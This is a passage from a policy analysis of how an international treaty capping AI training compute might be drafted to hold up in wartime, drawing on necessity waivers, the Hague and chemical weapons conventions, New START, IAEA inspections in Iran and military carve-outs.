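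The breadth of the danger makes a plea of necessity harder to sustain. A state cannot rely on necessity if its breach would seriously harm an essential interest of the international community as a whole. If a court accepted that a model above the threshold might escape human control, the plea would fail on that condition alone, even without an absolute clause. If the court did not accept this, the government would still have to show that breaking the cap was the only way to avert the peril it cited.

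Drafters can remove some of the exposure. Because Article 62 depends on what the parties actually foresaw, the parties can record in the treaty that they foresaw war, including war against a state outside the treaty and against a party that cheats. Article 60 gives way to any provision on breach in the treaty itself, so they can also state that one party's violation does not release the others from the cap. These two provisions would probably have more legal effect than the words "under any circumstances". They would also be much harder to negotiate, because each government would have to promise in advance to keep to the cap even if it sees its enemy cheating.

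### The waiver for cultural property

Some treaties openly allow exceptions for military necessity and regulate them, the opposite of a ban that binds under any circumstances. In December 1943, General Dwight Eisenhower warned his commanders in Italy that "military necessity" was sometimes used to mean military or even personal convenience. Seven weeks later, Allied bombers destroyed the abbey of Monte Cassino in the belief that German troops were using it. German troops were not using the abbey, but they moved into the ruins afterwards, which made excellent defensive positions.

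Article 4 of the 1954 Hague Convention bars armies from attacking cultural property or using it in ways that expose it to attack, but a party may waive these duties where military necessity "imperatively requires" it. The convention does not define those words or, for ordinary cultural property, specify the rank of officer who must decide. The rules are stricter for a small class of specially protected sites, where only the commander of a division or larger force may decide, and must warn the enemy if circumstances permit. The convention allows no waiver of the bans on reprisals against cultural property and on looting, which no army needs to do to win a battle.

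The United States and Britain were among the states that insisted on the waiver in 1954, but the United States ratified the convention only in 2009 and Britain only in 2017. A necessity clause in an AI agreement might likewise fail to bring in the major powers quickly.

The Second Protocol, agreed in 1999, narrowed the waiver by giving "imperatively" a testable meaning. An army may attack cultural property only while the property's function makes it a military objective and no feasible alternative offers a similar advantage. A battalion commander or more senior officer must make the decision, unless circumstances make that impossible, and the army must give warning if circumstances permit. Stricter rules apply to sites under "enhanced protection", where the order to attack must normally come from the highest operational level of command.

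The Protocol's tests work for buildings because an officer can usually see what the enemy is doing with them. If a gun is firing from a church tower, both sides know it. The waiver also affects one building at a time, and using it doesn't entitle the enemy to shell another church.

### An equivalent for AI training

A comparable clause for a training cap might read like this:

1. A party at war may train one model above the limit if military necessity imperatively requires it and no other feasible measure would offset the enemy's advantage.
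2. Only its head of government may invoke this article, in writing.
3. The party must show the treaty's technical body, from at least two independent kinds of source, that the enemy is training above the limit. Three experts from neutral states decide within 14 days. Unless they approve, the limit stands.
4. The technical body informs every party, including the accused, on the day of the request, and asks the accused to admit inspectors.
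5. The run may be no larger than the enemy's suspected run and never above 10^25 FLOP. Approval lapses after 45 days, or at once if the accusation proves false.
6. The party deletes the model under supervision when the war ends or when the accusation proves false.

This is stricter than the Protocol in several ways. A battalion commander may have minutes to decide about a church tower, but a large training run takes days or weeks and is a national decision, so there is less reason to let the warning depend on circumstances. Prior approval is needed because a time limit alone would achieve little. At the usual 40% of full speed, 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days, and 100,000 could finish it in about three days.

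Suppose that two parties are at war and one says that its rival is secretly training at 10^25 FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit. Its evidence is satellite images of a hot, busy data centre. But armies use the same chips to run models, which the treaty allows, and they do so more in wartime. Suppose also that the experts start from a 20% chance that the rival is cheating, and that such images would flag 90% of forbidden runs but also 30% of innocent data centres. One positive finding raises the chance to 43%, and a second from an independent, equally reliable source raises it to 69%. The accuser would then have met the clause's requirement for two kinds of evidence, but there would still be a 31% chance that the accusation was wrong.

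A falsely accused rival could clear itself by admitting inspectors, but it might well refuse to open a military data centre in the middle of a war at its enemy's request. The experts could take the refusal as guilt and approve the run. The rival would then have official notice that its enemy is training above the limit, which is far better evidence than its accuser ever had, and it could invoke the same clause. One false accusation could therefore lead both states to train forbidden models. The drafters could bar a party from invoking the waiver against an approved run, but then an innocent state would have to stay under the cap while its enemy lawfully exceeded it, which no government would accept.

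Suppose instead that the accusation is true, that the rival began ten days before the request, and that each side has 10,000 H100s. The rival finishes on day 19. The accuser gets approval on day 14 and finishes on day 43. The waiver therefore gives it parity 24 days late, which could matter in a long war but would be useless in a short one.

It might also fail the clause's own first condition. A belligerent that knows where the forbidden run is taking place may be able to cut its power, sabotage it or, if the site is a lawful target, bomb it. Any of these would offset the enemy's advantage without a second model. If the belligerent doesn't know the location, it will usually have only weak evidence that the run exists. But a defector may reveal a run without knowing the site, and bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centre may be more dangerous than matching its model. A waiver would be most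 defensible in these cases, but a government could easily claim to be in one.

The best argument for the clause is that a frightened government will break an absolute cap, as Ukraine seems to have broken the mine ban, and that a regulated departure is better than a secret one. The neutral experts would at least see the evidence, and the run would have a ceiling. But the government would have little reason to use the clause, because it would have to show its intelligence to foreigners, warn its enemy and wait two weeks for permission that may not come. A government frightened enough to break the cap will probably skip the procedure. If the drafters relax the procedure to make it attractive, they end up with something like Rendulic's standard, under which an honest mistake excuses the breach.

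Waivers for military necessity are also a poor fit for a training cap because deleting a model afterward may not remove every copy. If an army is allowed to attack a church because the enemy has put a gun in it, the waiver ends when the gun is gone, and the army goes back to sparing the building. A model trained under a waiver still exists when the necessity is over, and its owner may already have copied it, which takes only minutes. A training cap should therefore have no waiver.

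Some AI duties could include an exception for military necessity, because departures from them can be corrected. If an enemy is bombing a monitored data centre, its owner has a good reason to move the chips before inspectors can arrive. A clause could let the head of government order the move, with notice to the technical body within 48 hours and a recount at the new site within 30 days. A state could abuse this clause to hide chips for a month, which is long enough for a forbidden training run on 10,000 chips, so the clause would have to allow only a small number to be moved at a time. With 500 chips, the same run would take about 19 months.

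## Choosing between outcome and process obligations

A process obligation requires a state to follow a procedure, such as reporting when chips are moved, auditing or admitting inspectors. An outcome obligation requires that a stated result shall or shall not occur, and a ban on training a certain model is one example. An AI treaty would need both, and its drafters have to decide which duties should bind "under any circumstances". If a company moves its chips out of a bombed building and reports the move late, inspectors can count the chips again afterward, but training a forbidden model is harder to undo.

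### Results, effort and procedure

International lawyers use three slightly different categories. Under an obligation of result, a state must bring about or avoid a particular outcome, and trying hard is no defence. Under an obligation of conduct, often called due diligence, a state must make a reasonable effort, and if it does, it isn't responsible for harm that happens anyway. Procedural obligations require specific steps, such as warning a neighbouring state before building a dam.

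In July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied these categories to climate change in an advisory opinion, holding that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. Drawing on its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, the Court explained that a state must use all the means reasonably available to it to prevent harm, but need not succeed "whatever the circumstances". These means include making and enforcing rules, assessing risks, and notifying and consulting other states where appropriate. How much a state must do depends on its capabilities and situation, although the Court set a stringent standard for the climate because the danger is general and urgent.

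The Court held that the duty of prevention does not require states to succeed "whatever the circumstances", a phrase close to the "under any circumstances" of the weapons treaties. States can promise more in a treaty, but adding an absolute clause to a duty of due diligence would change little. The duty would still apply in war, but a court would expect less of a government whose regulators had been called up for military service and whose data centres had no power.

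The distinction affects a training cap because private companies train most frontier models. A government that agrees to "no training run above 10^24 FLOP" makes two promises. The first is that it will never train such a model or order anyone else to, and it can keep that promise in any war. The second is that no company on its territory will train one, which it can only try to ensure by legislating, inspecting and punishing. In the chemical and mine conventions, the absolute clauses cover what the state itself does, and separate articles require it to outlaw the same conduct by people under its jurisdiction.

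An AI treaty should copy this arrangement. Otherwise, one dishonest firm could put a careful government in breach of its most serious obligation. A government could still abuse the arrangement by quietly encouraging a company to break the rules and then claiming that its regulators had failed. The law of state responsibility treats a training run that a government directs as the government's own act, but during a war other states would struggle to prove that the government had directed it.

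Process obligations can be as strict as outcome obligations. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, each party must submit a national plan every five years, and a party that doesn't submit one breaches that obligation even if it tried. The vaguest duties in an AI treaty would probably be those that require "appropriate" safety measures.

### Where weapons treaties put the absolute phrase

In the Chemical Weapons Convention, the phrase "never under any circumstances" applies only to the core prohibitions. The provisions requiring states to declare stocks, destroy them and admit inspectors do not use it. The Mine Ban Convention also limits the phrase to its core prohibitions and omits it from the duties to destroy stocks within four years, clear mined land within ten and report every April.

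A state can always refrain from using a weapon, even if it loses a battle as a result, but clearing a minefield takes trained people, money and safe roads. The mine convention therefore lets a state request more time to clear mined land, and the request must describe the circumstances that impede the work. Ukraine obtained an extension in 2023 and now has until December 2033.

Even in peacetime, Russia and the United States both missed the chemical convention's final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their stockpiles. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. Few governments considered these delays comparable to a gas attack. If the convention's "under any circumstances" clause had covered the deadlines, both countries would have broken the same promise that Bashar al-Assad broke by using chemical weapons, which would have weakened that promise.

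A duty to act also lets states plead force majeure, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event makes performance "materially impossible". A country that has been bombed can plead this for failing to host inspectors, but hardly for training a prohibited model. Drafters could exclude the plea, but governments would then be promising to do things that an enemy could prevent.

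### New START after Russia's suspension

New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, is the clearest recent example of the difference between outcome and process obligations. Its outcome obligations limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its process obligations allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year and required regular exchanges of data and notifications when weapons moved. By early 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

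The process obligations failed in stages:

- In March 2020 both sides paused inspections because of the pandemic.
- In August 2022, six months into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume.
- On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. The Russian foreign ministry said that Russia would still respect the numerical limits and would give notice of missile launches under a separate agreement from 1988.
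- The United States called the suspension legally invalid but withheld its own data from March and most of its notifications from June. It also said that it would keep to the limits.

The limits therefore lasted until the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, almost six years after inspections stopped and almost three years after Russia suspended its participation. But in its report on 2024, the US State Department could no longer confirm that Russia was within the warhead limit. It thought Russia might have exceeded the limit slightly for part of the year, though it saw no large breach.

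Putin's reasons for suspending New START are directly relevant to data centre inspections. Ukrainian drones had struck a Russian bomber base in December 2022, and Putin accused Western countries of helping with such attacks while asking to inspect the same bases. A government that thinks the countries sending inspectors are helping its enemy will not let them in for long, whether or not it is right.

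### Iran and its inspectors

Inspections of Iran's nuclear sites stopped when other states attacked them. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck three nuclear sites nine days later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, had been inspecting those sites until the attacks. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the inspectors left. Some returned in August to the power station at Bushehr. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran abandoned the agreement in November after the IAEA's board censured the country.

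The war that began on 28 February 2026 made matters worse. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* notes that attackers hit nuclear facilities again. In a report of 13 November, the IAEA asked Iran for "incremental steps" toward letting its inspectors back. In the previous quarter they had inspected only Bushehr, which the attacks had not damaged, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran had still not opened the sites bombed in June 2025.

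Iran has mostly argued that inspections are impossible for now, rather than that the duty has lapsed. In September 2026 it called normal safeguards under attack "materially impracticable" (*Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression*, by the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, 2026). That is close to a plea of force majeure but falls short of one, because the plea requires impossibility, not just difficulty. In November Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Its ambassador argued that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reversed cause and effect (PressTV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, had told the UN Security Council in October that access was "Iran's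 legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

Both sides have a point. Inspectors can't safely visit a site that may be bombed next week, and one of the states demanding access bombed the sites. But Iran also kept the bombed sites closed during the months of relative calm between the two wars.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iran has an outcome obligation not to make nuclear weapons. Outsiders now have much less evidence about whether it is complying. The agency estimates that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency has not been able to account for this material since.

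### Do process duties always fail first?

New START and Iran suggest that inspections fail early and that prohibitions survive longer, at least on paper. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and they aren't closely matched. Russia was fighting Ukraine, which had no part in New START, whereas the United States and Israel bombed facilities that the IAEA inspected. The warhead limits were also easy to keep, because Russia and the United States already had more warheads than they needed. A government at war might find a training cap much harder to keep.

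Syria is a counterexample. In 2013 and 2014, during its civil war, international inspectors supervised the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. The process worked, but the government went on using chlorine and killed dozens of people with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. In Ukraine, the IAEA has since September 2022 kept staff at the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, where both Russia and Ukraine see some benefit in having a witness.

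India and Pakistan offer the most useful exception. Under a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, they have exchanged lists of those installations every 1 January since 1992, including after the Kargil war of 1999 and the fighting of May 2025. The lists are short, both sides exchange them on the same day, and neither has to admit inspectors. Each government also has a reason to list a site, because the agreement protects only the sites it covers.

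Process duties therefore seem to last when they demand little of the state that performs them and also benefit it. Duties that give foreigners access to sensitive sites are the most likely to break down, and an AI treaty would depend heavily on them.

### The case for relying on process

Supporters argue that process duties fit AI better than a fixed ban does. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. They propose constraints on the process of development and deployment, which outsiders can verify and audit, in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026).

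One advantage of process obligations is that auditors can respond to what they find. A compute threshold treats two runs of 9 × 10^23 FLOP alike, even if one produces a harmless translation model and the other a model that can break into power stations. An auditor who tests both will notice the difference. Process obligations also don't require a definition of superintelligence in advance.

Governments and companies also accept process duties more readily. The six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. No comparable group has accepted a ceiling on training. But this readiness is partly a reason for caution, because a company can complete every step of an audit and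 still build a dangerous model if the auditor has no power to stop it.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) combines the two approaches. It proposes a compute threshold above which developers would face rigorous oversight, whereas MIRI's draft would prohibit training above its highest threshold. This design is weak in war because auditors may lose access to data centres. The treaty would then have to either forbid all runs above the threshold or let them continue without oversight. A drafter should specify which in the text, and forbidding them is the safer default. The threshold would then become an outcome obligation once the oversight process failed. A government might respond by letting the auditors stay, since expelling them would end its right to train above the threshold.

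### Inspectors in defence data centres

Most plans for verifying an AI treaty begin with on-site inspections. MIRI describes inspectors who visit data centres, count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras for continuous monitoring. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access at first, so that inspectors can tell whether chips are training a new model or running an old one. The researchers hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will later reduce the number of visits. Until such mechanisms exist, verification relies on the kind of access that Russia and Iran withdrew.

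*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), by the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, explains why governments would resist this even in peacetime. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every large training run in advance. To check a declaration, a monitor might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The same data could reveal how fast the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites serve national security. The other side could also store the records and analyse them years later with better AI.

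Daley describes a loop that makes the problem worse. A state that fears spying hands over less data. The other side is then less certain that the state is complying, and its domestic critics demand stricter checks. These require more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology doesn't necessarily break the loop, because the software that detects a forbidden run is also good at inferring secrets.

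The fear has a basis in history. In the 1990s American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the units that guarded Saddam Hussein. In December 1998, the day after the inspectors left, the United States and Britain began bombing Iraq, and their targets included the same security organisations.

Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that the monitoring system should separate the answer to the compliance question from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this other information in six limited tasks, but Daley concedes that nobody has shown it can be done across a whole treaty against a hostile state. His scheme also assumes that each side values early warning about the other more than it values concealment. Two states at war would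 badly want warning, but they would also have far more to hide.

It might help to decide before a war what inspectors do not need to see. A sealed meter that reports only whether a cluster's total computation stayed under a limit would reveal less than a camera. But a state at war could refuse to transmit the reading, since even a daily "yes" would show the enemy that the site is working.

### Declared sites as targets

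A state that declares its data centres gives other governments a list of possible targets. In early March 2026, during the war on Iran, Amazon reported that drones had directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. Mahmood writes that Ukrainian drones have also attacked three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, and have considerably damaged Russia's AI programme. That claim deserves more caution because it comes from an opinion column.

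The attackers had not found these sites through an arms control treaty. Large data centres use a great deal of power and are hard to hide, and companies often advertise where they are. Declaring an address would therefore give an enemy little, but declaring which building holds the most chips, or which one serves the air force, would be much more useful for targeting.

Drafters could have states file these details with a neutral secretariat and publish only totals. They could also forbid attacks on declared sites, as India and Pakistan have done, which would give governments a reason to declare them. Such a ban would probably work only for civilian data centres. Under the laws of war, a data centre that runs an army's targeting software can be a lawful target, and few armies would give up the right to attack it.

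Relying on one party to accuse another is a further weakness. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to demand a challenge inspection at short notice, but no member has ever done so. Uppsala University (2026) published a proposal to address this with an AI inspectorate that would monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services. Unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, so no state would have to accuse a violator that had a powerful ally. In a war, this would spare neutral governments from having to decide whether to accuse one of the warring states. It would not get inspectors into the site, however, and wartime demand for computing would set off many false alarms.

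### Why a training cap needs process duties

If process duties are so fragile, a drafter might choose an absolute ban on large training runs and omit process duties altogether. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty worked with almost none. Early that year, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, so the treaty they signed that summer banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It requires no inspections, and both countries complied by moving their tests underground.

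An AI treaty can't easily copy this solution, because satellite images of a busy data centre don't show whether it is training a model or running one. Without reports, meters or inspectors, each government would have to guess whether the other was obeying the cap. In the worst case, a government would obey the cap only until it convinced itself that its enemy had stopped doing so.

A second problem is that a fixed cap becomes less effective even if everybody obeys it, because training methods keep improving, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. If the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third every year, a model trained at the limit of 10^24 FLOP after a two-year war would match one that would have needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. After about 18 months, a model trained at the limit would already match one that would have needed 5 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, roughly what OpenAI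 used for gpt-oss-120B.

The rate is uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute language models required to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months gives an eightfold gain over two years, close to the figure above, while the ends of the range give gains of about 28-fold and 3-fold. AI systems that speed up the research could increase the rate. If the compute required fell tenfold each year, then after two years the same cap would allow models that had once taken 10^26 FLOP to train, well beyond GPT-4.

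Compute used after training adds to the problem. Daley points out that a model can gain new abilities without more training by reasoning for longer when people use it. A cap on training would not cover these gains.

To address this, MIRI would restrict the research as well. *Article VIII* on the website of If Anyone Builds It would cover more efficient training methods, ways to spread training across many places or run it on consumer hardware, and work on forms of AI beyond machine learning. This restriction is also an outcome obligation, and it is harder to check than the cap. A few people with laptops can devise a better algorithm, though they need larger computers to test it properly. A government at war would probably classify the work, and outsiders would learn of it only from a defector or from a model that was suspiciously good for its size.

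Another answer is to adjust the limit, which Scher and colleagues allow for. But two governments at war are unlikely to meet to do this, and a vote for a tighter limit would need the consent of the side benefiting from the current one. The treaty could instead lower the limit automatically unless the parties agree otherwise, so that reductions would continue during a war without a meeting. If the limit started at 10^24 FLOP and was divided by three each year, it would be about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two.

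Lowering the cap on a schedule has drawbacks. If research slowed down, the cap would tighten faster than the danger grew, restricting hospitals and universities unnecessarily. After a little over four years it would reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft begins to require monitoring. An army would also accept a fixed cap more readily, because it could lawfully get better models every year. A falling cap would take away those improvements just when the army most wants them. Still, drafters who choose a fixed cap should admit that it would slow the increase in capability, not stop it.

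### Matching the wording to the duty

For a drafter deciding where to put "under any circumstances", it is more useful to ask whether a duty requires restraint or action than whether it concerns outcome or process. A state can always refrain from training a forbidden model, breaking a seal, falsifying a log or blinding a monitoring satellite, so these duties can bind absolutely, even though the last three concern process. New START and earlier nuclear treaties forbade interference with the satellites that each side used to watch the other. War can make it impossible to file reports or admit inspectors, so those duties need a rule for that case, such as a fixed period for restoring access.

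A promise to keep records now and hand them over later is a weak substitute for inspection. In February 2021 Iran stopped sharing the recordings from some of the IAEA's cameras but agreed to store them. The agency never received the recordings, and in June 2022 Iran had many of the cameras removed. A gap in a uranium plant's records is serious, but the uranium must still be stored somewhere, whereas a gap of a few weeks at a large data centre could hide an entire training run that leaves only a file.

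| Obligation | Kind | Who can observe a breach in war | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state does not train above the cap | Outcome, restraint | Enemy intelligence and insiders; inspectors if they can stay | Often only when someone uses or leaks the model |
| The state prevents companies from training above the cap | Due diligence | Its own regulators and courts | A company's run comes to light and the state cannot show that it enforced the law |
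| No large clusters outside monitored sites | Outcome, partly due diligence | Satellites for large sites; almost nobody for small ones | Missing chips in a later count |
| No restricted research | Outcome, partly due diligence | Colleagues, defectors and spies | A model performs far better than its compute would suggest |
| Report chips and training runs | Process, action | Every party that should receive the report | A missing report shows at once, a false one perhaps never |
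| Admit inspectors | Process, action | The inspectors | An immediate refusal, which may mean cheating or real danger |
| Leave seals, meters and logs intact | Process, restraint | Remote monitors while the link works; inspectors afterward | A broken seal, a lost signal or a gap in the log |
| No attack without human approval | Outcome, restraint | The attacking army's own staff | Internal records or testimony, usually long after the attack |
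| No deployment of superintelligence | Outcome, restraint | Insiders at first, then possibly everyone | Possibly too late for anyone to respond |

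## Alternatives to an absolute clause

If governments refuse to write "under any circumstances" into an AI treaty, or seem likely to break that commitment, a drafter can borrow weaker wording that states have already accepted elsewhere. The options range from exempting armies entirely to holding a state to its promises until the fighting ends. Most depend on physical facts about aircraft, uranium or sea straits that often have no equivalent in AI.

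### Leaving the armed forces out

A military carve-out leaves armed forces or national defence outside a treaty's scope, in peace as well as in war. The Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) has one: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The drafters took this wording from the organisation's founding statute, according to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention also lets parties exempt work that protects their national security, provided that they respect international law and their own democratic institutions. It exempts most research on systems that are not yet available for use, so a training run would usually fall outside it even without military involvement.

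The European Union's AI Act has a similar exclusion. *Article 2 Scope*, a compliance website's copy of the text as amended in 2026, exempts systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The preamble, in the Council of the EU's text, justifies this on the grounds that public international law is a better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. Under the preamble, a company that sells one system to both armies and hospitals has to comply with the Act, but the armies using it do not. If a military system later goes into civilian use, its new user has to make it comply. A commentary on Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, predicts that officials will find it hard to separate national security from ordinary public security.

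Radio rules have had a military carve-out for much longer. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Under Article 48 of its constitution, members "retain their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations", although these must follow the rules on distress calls and harmful interference "so far as possible". ITU's *Summary of Decisions of the 90th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2022) describes complaints about how governments use this freedom. A state that registers a frequency for a satellite has to start using it by a deadline. When ITU officials began checking whether certain frequencies were in use, some governments reportedly invoked Article 48 to stop the investigation and keep their rights. Others reportedly invoked it for frequencies that had no military use. Guidance from a 2015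 conference barred officials from asking more questions once a government had explicitly invoked the article.

Carve-outs are popular because they make agreement easier. The United States, Britain and Israel all signed the Council of Europe's convention on the first day. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest case for starting with civilian AI. The paper notes that private companies lead the field, with American firms investing about $47 billion in AI in 2022 and the US government about $3 billion. It adds that states already know how to regulate civilian industries across borders, such as airlines and shipping, whereas arms control is slow and often fails. Civilian rules would also influence armies, because armies buy civilian technology, and inspectors could test their methods on companies first. Trager and colleagues still want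 states to pursue military limits in parallel.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which co-wrote *International Agreements on AI Safety*, campaigns for an AI safety treaty that would ideally cover public- and private-sector models for civilian or military use, as MIRI's cap does.

Trager and colleagues have the better argument for regulating civilian AI first under the system they propose, in which an international body certifies national regulators and members refuse imports from countries that fail. That system would do a good deal of good even if armies ignored it. But companies could evade a training cap that covered only civilian AI, which the proposal defines as everything except what is built "under the direct authority of the state" for purposes such as defence or intelligence. If a company wanted to train a model above the cap, the defence ministry could sign a contract and put an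 officer in formal charge, and the run would no longer be civilian. The European rule would apply once the company offered the model to hospitals, which is soon enough for a rule about safe use but too late for a rule about training. Trager and colleagues cite the lead of private companies as a reason to regulate civilian AI first, but that lead makes this relabelling easier, since several of the leading developers already work for the Pentagon.

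### Freedom of action in war

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the basic treaty on civil aviation, also has a carve-out, since it applies only to civil aircraft. Under Article 89, its provisions also "shall not affect the freedom of action" of states affected by a war, whether fighting or neutral. The same applies to a state that declares a national emergency and notifies the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

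This has advantages. Nobody has to argue about whether there has been a fundamental change of circumstances, and the treaty stays in force, so flights can resume under the old rules when the war ends. Nearly every country has joined the treaty.

But the convention does not define "war". In 1971, after hijackers seized an Indian airliner, India closed its airspace to Pakistani aircraft only, which the peacetime rules forbid. Zhang (2023), in *Protection of aviation security through the establishment of prohibited airspace*, reports India's argument that "war" included military tension short of fighting, and the period after a war if a country's security still required freedom of action. The two countries had last fought in 1965. ICAO's council rejected India's objection to its jurisdiction without giving reasons, and the International Court of Justice did not settle the meaning of "war" either.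 Zhang would limit it to actual armed conflict between states, whether or not anyone has declared war. This definition would have ruled out India's claim but would cover the European governments that closed their skies to Russian aircraft in February 2022.

Even this narrower reading would be too wide for a cap on AI training. Under a clause like Article 89, an American promise to limit training would have stopped binding on the day the war on Iran began, although the promise would mainly concern China, which was not in the war. China, as a neutral state affected by the war, could then have claimed the same freedom. Releasing a state only from its obligations to its enemy would not solve this, because a large model trained for use against Iran would be as useful against China. That kind of release suits airspace better, since a government can close its airspace to one country's aircraft and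 leave it open to the rest.

The emergency clause would be worse, since governments declare emergencies easily. The emergency President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than four decades later.

### A monitored exemption

Nuclear inspectors face a version of the same problem with submarines. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids most of its members to make nuclear explosives, but not to use nuclear material for other military purposes. When diplomats wrote the standard inspection agreement, INFCIRC/153, in the early 1970s, some countries wanted to keep open the option of naval reactors. Paragraph 14 therefore lets a state take material out of safeguards, the inspections and accounts that show where it is:

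1. The state tells the IAEA what the activity is. It declares that the material will not go into nuclear explosives, and that the use breaks no promise it has made to keep the material for peaceful purposes.
2. The state and the agency agree on the period or circumstances, as far as they can identify them, and on reporting. The agency may not demand classified information, and it has no power to approve or reject the military activity itself.
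3. The state keeps the agency informed of how much material is outside safeguards and what it consists of.
4. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The paragraph leaves a loophole because a state could withdraw fuel from safeguards for a submarine it never meant to finish. By outside estimates, one American-type submarine carries a few hundred kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, and the IAEA treats about 25 kilograms as enough for a bomb. No state used the paragraph in its first 50 years. Australia, which plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines from the United States and Britain, has since begun discussing an arrangement with the IAEA. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium, and the reactors are to arrive as sealed units, which would make the fuel hard to remove.

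Applied to AI, the exemption would let an army take chips out of monitored facilities to run its models, in return for a promise not to train new ones. This would answer the strongest military objection to controls on chips. But 10,000 H100s could reach MIRI's training limit in about three days. Misuse would also be harder to detect than with submarine fuel. Inspectors can measure returned uranium and ask the state to account for any that is missing, but returned chips look the same whatever they have computed.

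A drafter could limit how many chips are exempt. If those chips must not be able to reach 10^24 FLOP within a year, the whole army could have only about 80 H100s, far too few to serve thousands of officers. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, it could have about 7,900. A monitored exemption is therefore much easier to combine with a high cap than with a low one.

It might be better to make exempt chips bad at training. Training a large model requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, whereas running a finished model does not, so MIRI's draft would let its technical body restrict the bandwidth between chips. Inspectors could install slow connections and seals before the chips left the monitored facility, then check them on return. This is the closest equivalent to a sealed reactor. An army could still break the seals during a war, and engineers keep finding ways to train over slow connections.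 Still, this looks like the most promising of the weaker designs for chips that run military models, because the army would get most of what it needs without a right to train.

### A separate schedule for war

The Montreux Convention of 1936 governs the Turkish Straits, which connect the Black Sea to the Mediterranean. It has one set of rules for peace and others for war:

- In peacetime, warships may pass after giving notice. Countries without a Black Sea coast face limits on total tonnage, and their ships may stay in that sea for only 21 days.
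- If Turkey considers itself threatened with imminent danger of war, it may decide which warships pass. The League of Nations could object, but the League no longer exists.
- In a war in which Turkey is neutral, the warring states' warships may not pass, with a few exceptions, chiefly for ships returning to their home bases.
- If Turkey is at war, it decides about all warships.

Turkey applied the rule for wars in which it is neutral in February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia later lost several ships in the Black Sea, including its flagship there, the Moskva, and could not bring in warships from its other fleets to replace them. The rules held because they already covered a war of this kind, so Russia could hardly say that circumstances had changed. They also became stricter for the states at war, the opposite of what Article 89 of the Chicago Convention does.

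An AI treaty could have separate rules for wartime. In peacetime, MIRI's draft treaty would permit training runs between its monitoring threshold and its cap if inspectors approve them. The wartime rules could keep the cap and forbid a belligerent any run in this range while it keeps inspectors out. In return, the state would get some relief, such as longer reporting deadlines or an exemption for some chips with slow connections. This is close to an absolute clause, since the cap never lapses, but it requires nothing that bombing could make impossible.

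The weakness is that no country controls AI development the way Turkey controls the straits. Russia's ships have to pass within sight of Istanbul, and Turkey has a navy and a strong interest in enforcing the rules. The closest equivalent in AI is the supply of new chips, most of which come from factories in Taiwan that use Dutch machines. Taiwan and the Netherlands could stop deliveries to a belligerent, but they would have no control over the chips it already had, and a war over Taiwan might close the factories.

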